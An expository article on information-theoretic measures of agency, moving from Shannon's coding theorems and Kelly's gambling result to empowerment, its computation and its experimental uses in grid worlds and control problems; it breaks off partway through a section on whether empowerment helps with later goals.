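# Information-theoretic measures of agency and control: empowerment, bits of optimization and goal-directedness

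## What Shannon's measures guarantee

Information theory is the mathematical study of how to store and transmit data. Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Labs, founded the field in 1948. Researchers who study agents (anything whose actions affect its surroundings) now also use its unit, the bit, to measure how much an agent can control, how strongly a process pushes the world towards some outcomes, and how far behaviour aims at a goal. Empowerment, for example, treats an agent's actions as the input to a communication channel and its later situation as the output. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post on an online forum, opens with the hope that optimization might have a theory like Shannon's.

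The capacity of a noisy channel is computed from probabilities alone. It matters in communication because Shannon proved that reliable communication is possible below that rate and fails above it. His proof does not automatically apply when a researcher uses the formula for another purpose, so the resulting number may or may not limit anything an agent could try to do.

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, described the engineer's problem as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. He set meaning aside and treated the message as one of a set of possible messages, any of which the equipment must be able to handle. He measured the size of this set by the logarithm of the number of possible messages, because two punched cards should hold twice as much as one, even though the number of possible states is squared. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the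 bit, a word Shannon credited to the statistician J. W. Tukey.

### Four quantities

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a random variable, in bits. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

An outcome of probability 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, and an outcome of probability 1/8 carries three. Entropy is the average surprise. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* gives the example of a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D independently, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter. The entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum for four letters, if all four were equally likely, and zero if the source always emitted A.

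Mutual information is the number of bits, on average, that learning one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Here H(X|Y), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose an observer of the four-letter source learns only whether the letter was an A. Half the time it was, and no uncertainty remains. Otherwise B, C and D are still possible, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and 1.5 bits remain. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 bits, so the observer has gained 1.75 − 0.75 = 1 bit. Mutual information is symmetric, meaning that knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y by as much as knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X, and the formula does not identify either one as the cause of the other.

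KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is the average number of extra bits needed to describe draws from P with a code built for Q. An engineer who wrongly believes that the four letters are equally likely will spend 2 bits on each. The best code for the source averages 1.75, so the divergence is 0.25 bits per letter. The order of the two distributions matters. If the source emits only A, the same engineer uses 2 extra bits per letter. If the engineer builds a code for a source that emits only A, but the source can also emit B, the code has no codeword for B and the divergence is infinite. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the one they would have if they were independent.

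Channel capacity needs a channel first, which is any fixed table of probabilities for an output Y given an input X. The capacity is the largest mutual information between the two, over all ways of choosing the input:

C = max I(X;Y), over all distributions p(x).

Maximizing over input distributions can give a higher value than using every input equally often. Suppose a channel has three input symbols. The first always arrives intact, while each of the other two arrives as itself or as the other with equal probability. A sender who uses all three equally often conveys log₂3 − 2/3, or about 0.918, bits per use. A sender who uses the first symbol half the time conveys 1 bit per use, which no other distribution exceeds. The channel's capacity is therefore 1 bit, since the receiver can tell only whether the sender used the first symbol or one of the other two.

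### Two coding theorems

The source coding theorem says that no lossless code for a source of entropy H can average fewer than H binary digits per symbol, but that codes for long messages can come as close to H as desired. For the four-letter source, Shannon gave a code that reaches this limit, with A written as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, for an average of 1.75 digits per letter. The code reaches the limit exactly because every probability is a power of 1/2. With other probabilities, letters have to be encoded in blocks to approach the limit. If the letters are independent, encoding them in blocks of N requires at most 1/N of a digit per letter more than the entropy.

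The noisy-channel coding theorem does the same for capacity, and a binary channel that flips 10% of its bits at random makes a good example. One might guess that such a channel conveys 0.9 bits per use, since nine digits in ten arrive intact. Shannon explained why that cannot be right. If noise flipped half the digits, the same reasoning would credit the channel with half a bit per use, yet the receiver could do equally well by ignoring the channel and tossing a coin. The receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and that uncertainty is what has to come off the total. For a 10% error rate it amounts to

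0.1 × log₂(10) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits per digit.

By symmetry, the best input uses 0 and 1 equally often, so each digit has 1 bit of entropy. The capacity is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per use.

Shannon proved that at any fixed rate below this channel's capacity of 0.531 bits per use, there are codes that make the probability of error as small as desired, provided that the blocks are long enough. No code can do this at a rate above 0.531. For example, a sender who transmits at 0.6 bits per use leaves the receiver with at least 0.069 bits per use of uncertainty about the message, whatever the code. Shannon remarked that one would expect near-perfect reliability to require a rate near zero, as it does when the sender simply repeats each digit and the receiver takes a majority vote. Three repetitions cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, at a rate of a third of a bit per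 use, and five cut it to 0.9%, at a fifth of a bit per use.

Each theorem combines a proof that some code can approach the limit (achievability) with a proof that no code can beat it (the converse). An operational theorem proves both for a task defined without reference to the quantity in question. For example, counting digits and checking whether the message came back intact requires no notion of entropy. Either half alone is much weaker. The repetition code shows that a third of a bit per use with 2.8% errors is attainable, but not how much better another code might do. An upper bound of 1 bit per use holds for any binary channel, but no code can get near that rate on a channel this noisy.

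Achievability proofs also differ in whether they construct a code. Shannon gave an explicit code for one artificial channel, in which each block of seven digits arrives either intact or with exactly one digit flipped, all eight cases being equally likely. The code uses four message digits and three check digits that identify the position of any error, and it exactly meets the channel's capacity of 4/7 bits per digit. For channels in general, he showed only that good codes exist, by averaging over codes chosen at random.

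KL divergence also has an operational meaning, given by Stein's lemma. Suppose an observer sees n independent draws and must decide whether P or Q produced them, while keeping the chance of wrongly rejecting P below a fixed level. With the best test, the chance of mistaking Q for P shrinks like 2^(−n·D(P‖Q)) as n grows.

All of these results assume many independent repetitions. *The operational meaning of min- and max-entropy* (2008) uses the word "operational" only for quantities defined by an actual information-processing task, and notes that Shannon's entropy is almost the only one that matters when a process repeats many times independently. Other cases require other entropies. Someone who gets one guess at one letter from the four-letter source will guess A and be right half the time. The relevant measure for this task is the min-entropy, the negative logarithm of the best guess's probability,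 which is 1 bit, compared with a Shannon entropy of 1.75 bits. The difference matters for agents because many of them get only one attempt.

### A gambler with a noisy tip

Gambling is the classic case of a quantity having this kind of guarantee outside communication. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives the results of a chance event over a private wire before betting closes. If the event is a fair coin toss at even odds and the tip is right 90% of the time, the wire is the binary channel of the previous example.

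Staking everything on every bet maximizes the expected capital, which grows by a factor of 1.8 each time. It also leads to ruin with probability one, since a single wrong tip takes the lot. Kelly had the gambler stake a fixed fraction ℓ of current capital instead. A win multiplies capital by 1 + ℓ and a loss by 1 − ℓ, so the long-run growth rate, in doublings per bet, is

G = 0.9 × log₂(1 + ℓ) + 0.1 × log₂(1 − ℓ).

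The growth rate is largest when 1 + ℓ = 2 × 0.9, so ℓ = 0.8. It is then 0.531 doublings per bet, which equals the mutual information between the tip and the toss. The table shows how one unit of capital changes over ten bets with nine wins and one loss, the typical result when the tip is right 90% of the time.

| Fraction staked | Capital after nine wins and one loss | Doublings per bet |
|---|---|---|
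| 20% | 4.1 | 0.205 |
| 50% | 19.2 | 0.426 |
| 80% | 39.7 | 0.531 |
| 95% | 20.4 | 0.435 |
| 100% | 0 | ruin |

Kelly proved the same for any number of outcomes. When the odds are fair, the best growth rate equals the mutual information between outcome and tip. When the odds don't match the probabilities but the bookmaker takes no cut, a gambler can profit even without a tip, and a tip raises the best growth rate by the mutual information. This simple formula no longer holds when the bookmaker takes a cut.

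This task involves no code, and its goal, making money grow, is defined without mentioning information. The 80% rule shows directly that the growth rate is achievable. Kelly's proof that no gambler can do better covered only those who always respond to the same tip by betting the same fraction of their money, and he left other strategies for later theorems. If we measure growth in expected doublings, a short argument covers those strategies too. The tosses and the errors are independent, so whatever has happened so far, the next bet can add at most 0.531 expected doublings, and no scheme for varying the stake can average more.

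The result depends on reinvestment, as Kelly showed with a variation. Suppose the gambler's wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and does not let him reinvest his winnings. He should now stake the whole dollar every time. With a 90% tip he gains 80 cents a week on average. The wire's mutual information is still 0.531 bits, but it no longer measures what the tips are worth to him, because the task has changed.

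Kelly criticized some engineers who designed radar detectors to maximize the transmission rate. Radar involves no coding, so Shannon's theorem did not apply, but the engineers assumed that the rate must mean something anyway. Kelly wrote that such a procedure is unjustified without further analysis. He then supplied the analysis for gambling, which did not justify the procedure for radar.

### Properties, words and a test

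Another way to defend a formula is to list the properties a good measure should have and prove that only that formula has them. Shannon did this for entropy. He required that the measure vary continuously with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and add up correctly when someone splits a choice into stages. For instance, a choice among three options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 should carry as much uncertainty as a fair coin toss followed, half the time, by a choice between two options with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Both calculations give 1.459 bits. Up to the choice of unit, only entropy meets all three requirements.

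Shannon put little weight on the theorem that derives entropy from axioms. He called it "in no way necessary for the present theory" and said the real justification of his definitions lay in their implications, meaning the coding theorems. Kelly's example of radar engineers shows why he was right. The axioms apply equally to a radar set and a telegraph line, but people had a proof that maximizing the information rate was worthwhile only for the telegraph line.

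Axioms can also fail to single out one measure. Csiszár (2008), in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures*, surveyed many axiomatic results for entropy, KL divergence and their generalizations, and the resulting measure depends on which axioms are chosen. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves a result from a single strict requirement, that the uncertainty of a pair never exceed the sum of the two separate uncertainties and equal it only when the two are independent. Shannon's entropy meets this requirement, but so do Hartley's older measure, the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, and any weighted sum of the two. It takes a further requirement, continuity, to exclude Hartley's measure. For conditional entropy, *A complete characterisation of conditional entropies* (2026) derives a whole family of formulas from five natural axioms.

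That paper also gives the best reason to care about axioms, which is that tasks require them. In data compression, relabelling the letters does not change how difficult the job is, so any measure of that difficulty must not depend on the labels. A formula must satisfy such axioms to measure a task's difficulty, but satisfying them does not prove that it does.

Shannon objected to applying his theory in other fields just because its vocabulary seemed to fit. In a 1955 editorial, described in the chapter *TMI* of Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman's biography of Shannon, Louis de Rosa asked whether members of the Institute of Radio Engineers' information theory group, which he chaired, should branch out into management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon replied in a 1956 editorial, "The Bandwagon", that information theory had perhaps been given more importance than its accomplishments justified,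 and that its basic results pointed in a specific direction that need not be relevant to psychology or economics. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful elsewhere, but wrote that establishing this "is not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain" and would require hypotheses and slow experimental checking. In *The Early Days of Information Theory*, Pierce (1973) judged most of the papers on the subject up to 1950 irrelevant to Shannon's work.

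Kelly's paper came out in the same year as "The Bandwagon" and is a model of how to carry the theory into a new field properly. It suggests three questions for anyone who offers a number of bits as a measure of control, optimization or goal-directedness:

1. Which task, stated without the measure, does the measure govern?
2. Is there a converse, a proof that nobody can do better at that task than the measure allows?
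3. Is there achievability, a proof that somebody can do that well, or come as close as they like?

Capacity passes all three tests for communication, and so does mutual information for a gambler who reinvests. The radar engineers' criterion, in the form Kelly encountered, failed the first test. A measure can pass only some of the tests, and one with only a converse can still be a useful bound. A measure that fails all three may still describe something real, but a one-bit difference between two agents then has no proven consequence for what either can do.

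### Two inequalities for proving limits

Converses often rest on two general facts about mutual information. The data-processing inequality concerns a chain X → Y → Z, in which Z depends on X only through Y. In any such chain

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Processing can lose information about X but cannot add any. Xie's *Lecture 4*, a set of course notes from Duke University, says that no clever manipulation of the data improves inference. For example, a channel that flips a binary digit 10% of the time has a capacity of 0.531 bits. Passing its output through a second such channel raises the flip rate to 18% and lowers the capacity to 0.320 bits. Some processing loses no information about X. To estimate the bias of a bent coin, one can discard the order of the tosses and keep only the number of heads. The inequality requires the chain X → Y → Z, in which Z depends on X only through Y. If whoever produces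 Z has a second source of knowledge about X, the bound no longer applies.

Fano's inequality turns a shortage of information into a probability of error. Let V be one of M equally likely possibilities, and let V̂ be someone's guess at it. Then

P(error) ≥ 1 − (I(V;V̂) + 1) / log₂M.

If there are 1,024 equally likely possibilities (10 bits of uncertainty) and the guesser has 4 bits of information, the guess is wrong at least half the time. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains why. Two questions would remove any doubt left after the guess. The first is whether the guess was right, and the answer gives at most 1 bit. The second, needed only if the guess was wrong, is which of the other 1,023 possibilities is true.

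Fano's inequality is also useful outside communication. Suppose a laboratory has to find the 2 contaminated samples among 100 by testing pooled batches, and each test reveals only whether the batch contains a contaminated sample. There are 4,950 possible pairs, or about 12.3 bits of uncertainty, and each test yields at most 1 bit. The inequality then implies that any procedure needs at least 12 tests to keep its error rate at 1% or below. This is only a lower bound, and it doesn't show that 12 tests are enough.

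Scarlett and Cevher also give a version of the bound that counts a guess as correct if it falls within some tolerance of the truth. If at most N possibilities lie within that tolerance of any guess, log₂(M/N) replaces log₂M. With 1,024 possibilities and a tolerance that covers 16 of them, someone guessing with 4 bits of information will be wrong at least one time in six, compared with at least one in two if guesses had to be exact.

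The simple formula is useless for a choice between two possibilities, because its right-hand side is never positive. The full inequality still works, because it keeps the exact uncertainty about whether the guess was right instead of rounding it up to 1 bit. For Kelly's gambler, it implies that anyone with 0.531 bits of information about a fair coin toss must call it wrong at least 10% of the time, which is exactly how often the tip is wrong.

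## Empowerment: the capacity of the channel from actions to future states

Empowerment applies channel capacity to agents with almost no change to the formula. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed it in 2005 as a utility function (a score for how good a situation is) that would suit any creature or machine. The proposal amounts to the advice "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Designers usually write utility functions by hand, for one system and one task. Natural selection provides only sparse feedback, since an animal learns nothing from a mistake that kills it. The three researchers noticed that many specific goods give their owner options. Sugar lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places, rank gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money lets a person do more things. In the board game Othello, players with more available moves do better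 on average.

Counting the available actions would not measure this well. A hundred actions with the same result are no better than one, and a single action can have several results. Klyubin and his co-authors therefore treated acting as sending a signal. The sender is the agent's actuator, which transmits a sequence of n actions. The channel is the agent's body and surroundings, which together fix the probability of each later sensor reading given those actions. The receiver is the agent's own sensor, n steps later. The n-step empowerment of a state s is the capacity of this channel:

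Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁,…,Aₙ; Sₙ | s), over all distributions p(a₁,…,aₙ).

Empowerment was deliberately defined using the agent's own sensor, so effects the agent can't perceive don't count. For example, a neurosurgeon could notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire at will, but if the patient never perceives any effect, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Later papers often use the full state of the world instead of the sensor, which gives the same value when the agent can see everything.

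Empowerment doesn't depend on how the agent usually behaves, because it is a maximum over all distributions of actions. A bird on a branch has the same empowerment whether it is about to fly off or go to sleep.

### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world, the actions fix the resulting state, so the mutual information equals the entropy of that state. This entropy is largest when all reachable states are equally likely. The agent can make them so by picking one action sequence for each reachable state and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of reachable states.

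Suppose an agent on a square grid can move north, east, south or west, or stay where it is, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* gives the number of cells it can reach in n steps on open floor as 2n² + 2n + 1. In two steps it can reach 13 cells: its own, the four next to it, the four diagonal ones and the four two cells away in a straight line. If it starts in a corner, it can reach only 6 cells in two steps, because walls block the rest.

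| Steps | Cells from open floor | Empowerment (bits) | Cells from a corner | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 5 | 61 | 5.93 | 21 | 4.39 |

An agent that chose among all 25 two-step sequences with equal probability would convey 3.54 bits instead of 3.70, because the sequences are not spread evenly over the cells they reach. On open floor, five of them end where they began, while only one reaches the cell two steps north.

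In a deterministic world, the number of bits determines exactly how many outcomes an agent can choose from, even in a single attempt. An agent with 3.70 bits can bring about any one of 13 outcomes and no others.

### Noise and the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

Suppose an agent can only step left or right, and each step goes the wrong way 10% of the time. This is the binary channel with 10% errors from the previous section, so the agent's one-step empowerment is 0.531 bits. Shannon's theorem still applies, but to the odd task of sending reliable messages from the agent's actions to its sensor while someone repeatedly returns the agent to the same state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) also describes the operational meaning of empowerment as a coding statement about repeated uses.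 An agent that acts only once gets no benefit from long codes and has a 90% chance of ending up on the side it chose.

With noise there is usually no simple formula for the best distribution over action sequences. Researchers find it with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, an iterative method from 1972:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Work out the overall distribution of later states that these probabilities produce.
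3. For each sequence a, compute d(a), the KL divergence of its own distribution of outcomes from the overall one. A sequence with distinctive outcomes has a high d(a).
4. Average d(a) over the sequences, using their current probabilities. This is the current estimate of empowerment.
5. Multiply each sequence's probability by 2 to the power d(a), rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2. Stop when the estimate barely changes.

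For example, an agent might have three actions. The first always leads to the left room, the second always leads to the right room, and the third leads to either room with equal probability. Each action starts with probability 1/3, so the two rooms are equally likely. The first two actions have d = 1 bit, and the third has d = 0 because its outcome distribution matches the average over all three actions. Step 5 therefore doubles the weights of the first two actions and leaves the third unchanged.

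| Round | Left | Right | Random | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 8/17 | 8/17 | 1/17 | 0.941 |

The estimate approaches 1 bit as the probability of the random action approaches zero. The largest d(a) in any round is an upper bound on the capacity, so in this example the first round is enough to show that the capacity is at most 1 bit.

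Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, showed how much the choice of distribution over actions can matter. If 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another, choosing uniformly conveys only 0.08 bits, although the agent's two distinct options give it an empowerment of 1 bit. Long horizons make the problem worse. In a world with three states, one of them a trap, they examined a state from which the agent can always secure either of two outcomes. Over five steps, most of the 32 action sequences end in the trap, so choosing uniformly gives the equivalent of 1.14 distinct outcomes, while the best distribution still gives 2.

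The algorithm's main drawback is the amount of computation it requires. It needs the outcome probabilities of every action sequence, and an agent with five actions has 3,125 five-step sequences and almost ten million ten-step ones. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the algorithm as too slow for a robot to run while operating.

### Continuous worlds need noise

If an action can be any real number and a perfect sensor reads its effect to unlimited precision, the agent can encode unlimited information in the decimal places of a single action, so the capacity is infinite in every such state. Simulations with a finite list of actions have a related problem. Nearly every action sequence ends in a slightly different state, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sequences everywhere and can't be used to distinguish good states from bad ones. Jung et al. added random noise to the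 outcomes so that actions with almost the same effect count as almost the same action, then estimated d(a) from random samples.

The linear-Gaussian case has a direct solution. Suppose that an action A produces a reading gA + Z, where g is the gain and Z is Gaussian noise with variance N. The agent's power, meaning the mean square of its action, may not exceed P. Without this limit the agent could overcome any noise by spacing its actions further apart. The capacity is

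C = ½ log₂(1 + g²P/N).

With g = 1 and P = 1, noise of variance 0.01 gives an empowerment of 3.33 bits. Cutting the variance to 0.0001 raises empowerment to 6.64 bits, and it grows without limit as the variance approaches zero.

Real systems have many action and state variables, and they are rarely linear. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, set out the usual approximation. They let the system run without any control and work out how a small push at each moment would change the later state. This gives a matrix of sensitivities. They then assume Gaussian actions, add Gaussian sensor noise and compute the capacity of the resulting linear channel. A standard matrix decomposition (the singular value decomposition) splits that channel into independent ones with gains σ₁, σ₂ and so on. With noise of variance 1 in each, the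 capacity is the maximum of

½ log₂(1 + σ₁²P₁) + ½ log₂(1 + σ₂²P₂) + …

over all ways of dividing the total power P into P₁, P₂ and so on. The best division comes from a procedure called water-filling. Picture a tank whose floor has height 1/σ² under each channel, and pour in an amount P of water. The depth above each part of the floor is that channel's share of the power, so weak channels stay dry until the level reaches them. Two of the main sources, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, and Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, print this formula with σ where σ² belongs. The determinant formula that Shah and his co-authors give implies the squares.

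The power limit can change which of two states has the higher empowerment. Compare a state with one strong and one weak channel to a state with two medium ones:

| Squared gains | Empowerment at P = 0.5 (bits) | Empowerment at P = 3 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.70 | 2.25 |

A weak agent does better with the single strong channel, while a powerful one does better with two medium channels. In continuous worlds, both the number of bits and the ranking of states depend on settings the modeller chooses. Jung and his co-authors said that they did not fully understand analytically how noise, time step and horizon interact, and that they set them by trial and error.

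*C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026) defines empowerment in a deterministic continuous world as the logarithm of the volume of states that the agent can reach without a collision. When Daubt and Redder multiplied a simulated drone's navigation reward by a term of this kind, the drone's success rate in tests on 100 maps rose from 82% to as much as 99%, and the time it took to clear the obstacle rose from 6.56 to 7.63 seconds. The measure works as a safety score, but it is not a number of bits in Shannon's sense, because its value depends on the unit of measurement. For example, measuring a floor in square centimetres instead of square metres would add 13.3 bits to the empowerment of every state.

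### Feedback and whole trajectories

The 2005 definition is open-loop, since the agent fixes all n actions in advance and carries them out without adjusting to what it senses along the way. The definition also counts only the sensor reading after the last action. Changing either choice can change the empowerment value.

Suppose a box has three buttons, a door and a light. The light comes on in one of three colours at random, and the colour shows which button will open the door. The other two buttons do nothing. An agent that must choose its button before the light comes on will open the door one time in three whichever it picks, so its endpoint empowerment over the door is zero. If the outcome also includes the light's colour, the door and colour together give information about which button was pressed, and the best blind strategy (pressing all three buttons equally often) conveys 0.918 bits.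 A closed-loop agent that sees the light first can choose whether the door opens, so its empowerment over the door is 1 bit.

On the grid, counting whole trajectories raises empowerment even without feedback. All 25 two-step sequences on open floor trace different paths, so empowerment is 4.64 bits instead of 3.70. From a corner there are 11 distinct paths, or 3.46 bits.

Ordinary mutual information is the wrong measure once an agent reacts to what it sees. Imagine that rain falls on two successive days with the probability of independent fair coin tosses, and that someone carries an umbrella on the second day only if it rained on the first. The umbrella and the weather share 1 bit of mutual information, yet the umbrella has no effect on the weather. Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990 for channels with feedback, counts only influence that runs forward in time:

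I(A→S) = Σ I(A₁,…,Aₜ; Sₜ | S₁,…,Sₜ₋₁), summed over the steps t.

Each term measures how much information the actions so far provide about the next state, beyond what the earlier states already provide. In the umbrella example, every term is zero. When an agent chooses its actions without observing the states, directed information equals mutual information.

According to *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026), Capdepuy redefined empowerment in these terms in 2011. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) generalizes the definition to any window of actions and any window of observations, whether or not they overlap. Ruiz-Serra and co-authors use the closed-loop form over the whole trajectory, maximizing over all policies in which each action may depend on everything so far. This version is at least as large as the open-loop and endpoint versions, and is at most T log₂k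 bits for T steps and k actions. In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected feedback to greatly increase the computation but make little difference in most scenarios. The box shows that feedback can make a decisive difference when the agent learns something crucial on the way.

Recording more in the sensor or lengthening the horizon can make empowerment less useful. Salge and colleagues point out that if the sensor records every action the agent has taken, all action sequences become distinguishable and every state gets the same empowerment. Very long horizons have the same effect. In a connected maze of 100 cells, an agent with enough time can reach every cell from anywhere, so its empowerment is 6.64 bits in every cell.

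The windows also connect empowerment to older ideas about dynamical systems. Tiomkin and colleagues allow a gap between the actions and the states that count. When there is a single small action and the gap is very long, the sensitivities that determine empowerment become a version of Lyapunov exponents, the rates at which nearby trajectories of a system move apart. This version covers only the directions in which the agent can push. High empowerment in this case means that small actions have large later effects.

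### What an agent could do and what it does

Empowerment measures the influence that an agent could exert from a state, while effective empowerment is the directed information that a given policy actually generates from that state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that effective empowerment never exceeds empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over a set of policies that includes the agent's actual policy.

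Effective empowerment measures how much of the variety in an agent's behaviour shows up in the world, so it can be misleading as a measure of success. A walker on open floor who always goes two cells north has a potential empowerment of 3.70 bits at the endpoint, but its effective empowerment is zero because an observer who knows the policy learns nothing from where the walker ends up. It scores zero even though it arrives exactly where it meant to go, and so does an agent with any other fully predictable policy, however skilful. A walker who picks a two-step sequence at random has an effective empowerment of 3.54 bits without aiming at anything.

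*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) distinguishes the source distribution, which attains the capacity of a state, from the policy that an empowerment-seeking agent follows to reach states of high capacity. For example, a greedy agent in the corner of a large grid compares the neighbouring cells rather than choosing at random among the sequences that reach the six cells within two steps. It then moves one step along the wall, because this raises its two-step empowerment from 2.58 to 3 bits.

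### Variational estimators

When an agent sees the world through a camera, there are too many states for exact calculation. The usual remedy starts from a different way of writing the same mutual information, which *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) also uses. It is the average of log₂(p(a|s′)/p(a)), where p(a) is the probability of an action sequence and p(a|s′) is its probability once we know the resulting state s′. Nobody knows p(a|s′) exactly, so researchers train a decoder, typically a neural network, to guess the actions from the result. Call its guess q(a|s′). The average of

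log₂(q(a|s′)/p(a))

equals the true mutual information minus the average KL divergence of the true probabilities from the decoder's. Since KL divergence is never negative, this average is a lower bound, and training raises it by adjusting both the decoder and the distribution of actions.

These estimators therefore maximize the number of bits that a particular decoder can recover, which equals empowerment only if the decoder is perfect and the search over action distributions succeeds. Suppose four equally likely actions have four distinct results, so the agent has 2 bits of empowerment. A decoder that can only tell the first two actions from the last two yields an estimate of 1 bit. An agent that uses such estimates as its reward may prefer places where its actions are easy to decode over places where it has more influence. In the terms of the previous section, a high estimate is evidence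 of achievability, but a low one may mean either that the agent has little influence or that the decoder is poor.

Some versions also depart from capacity by limiting the entropy of the actions. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) maximizes the bound under such a limit to stop training from diverging. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the actions, so no state can score above the limit, however many options it offers.

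*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) compared the approximation with exact Blahut-Arimoto values in environments of at most 400 states, giving the estimator only images of 20 by 20 pixels. The two methods produced matching maps of high and low empowerment. If an agent only has to find the place with the most empowerment, the relative values matter more than the exact number of bits. The test doesn't show how close the bound is in large environments, where exact values aren't available for comparison.

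### Mazes, boxes and balancing poles

The first experiments tested whether empowerment singles out places that a person would also find interesting. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues used the same formula to compute an agent's five-step empowerment on an open grid with and without a box. Without a box, the value was 5.93 bits everywhere. A box that the agent could not move blocked some paths and lowered the value nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent could both push and see raised it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could then bring about more than 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. When the agent could push the box but not see it, the value was again 5.93 bits everywhere.

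They also mapped a 10 by 10 maze, where five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits in the most confined cells to 5.52 bits in the best connected ones. Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, so a local calculation gave a rough guide to a global property. This match is not guaranteed in general, and Salge and his co-authors note that it breaks down when something important, such as a movable box, lies beyond the agent's horizon.

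In another experiment in *Empowerment*, Klyubin and colleagues evolved sensors for an agent on a grid. A source on the grid emitted a signal whose strength fell with the square of the distance. The agent's sensor reported which of up to 20 sampling points received the strongest signal, and an evolutionary algorithm favoured sensors that gave high four-step empowerment. At the source, the best sensors reached 4.32 bits, the most that 20 different readings allow. Twenty cells east and twenty north of the source, the best reached 2.81 bits. Near the source, the sampling points formed a cluster that located the agent relative to the source, while far away they formed an arc that gave only the direction.

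*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) applied empowerment to a standard control problem, a pole hinged to a cart. The agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. Empowerment measured how much the agent's next ten pushes could influence the pole's final angle, and at each step the agent chose the push that led to the state with higher empowerment. The agent balanced the pole, although the calculation included no goal of balancing it. Beyond a critical angle the pole falls whatever the agent does, and empowerment drops to zero. Some states in which the pole leans but is swinging back up had 0.07 bits more empowerment than the upright position, but the agent could not reach them by its own actions.

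Jung and his colleagues extended the method to harder problems. A pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly swung back and forth to gather energy, then rose and stayed upright. Its path was nearly the same as under a controller optimized for that task. A simulated bicycle stayed up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions. The acrobot, a two-link robot that resembles a gymnast on a bar, swung up into a handstand and held it, but the researchers had given it a ready-made "balance" action from a conventional controller that worked only near the handstand. Empowerment guided the acrobot to the position where that action was useful.

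In all of these control problems, the state people wanted also gave the agent many options. Whether this holds depends on the agent's strength as well as the task. When Salge and his co-authors raised the power limit of their simulated pendulum, a ridge of high empowerment appeared around the lower resting position. With enough force, the pendulum could reach the states it needed to from there, and in some of those runs it stayed hanging down.

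## What empowerment proves about reaching later goals

Poles, pendulums and bicycles are a handful of favourable cases. Salge and colleagues hypothesised more generally that empowerment gives an AI system a motivation that doesn't depend on a particular task but helps with a range of goals. They offered this as a reason for doing the research, not as a result. Their argument rests on preparedness. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open, and they decide this without working through every possible future. Salge and colleagues proposed empowerment as a proxy for preparedness, and preparedness as a proxy for an organism's future fitness. Proving that empowerment helps with later goals requires a precise definition of "helps", and the answer depends heavily on that definition.

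### One attempt instead of many

Shannon's theorem gives empowerment a proven meaning for an agent that sends messages by acting many times from the same state. *A Tight Upper Bound for the Third-Order Asymptotics* (2012) defines a code as including a function that turns the channel's outputs back into a message, so a receiver has to use all the resulting states together to decide which message the agent sent.

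The previous section's agent, which steps the wrong way 10% of the time, can reliably send more than 500,000 bits over a million steps, even though about 100,000 of those steps go wrong. The code can correct these errors because it spreads each message over many steps, which an agent that acts only once cannot do.

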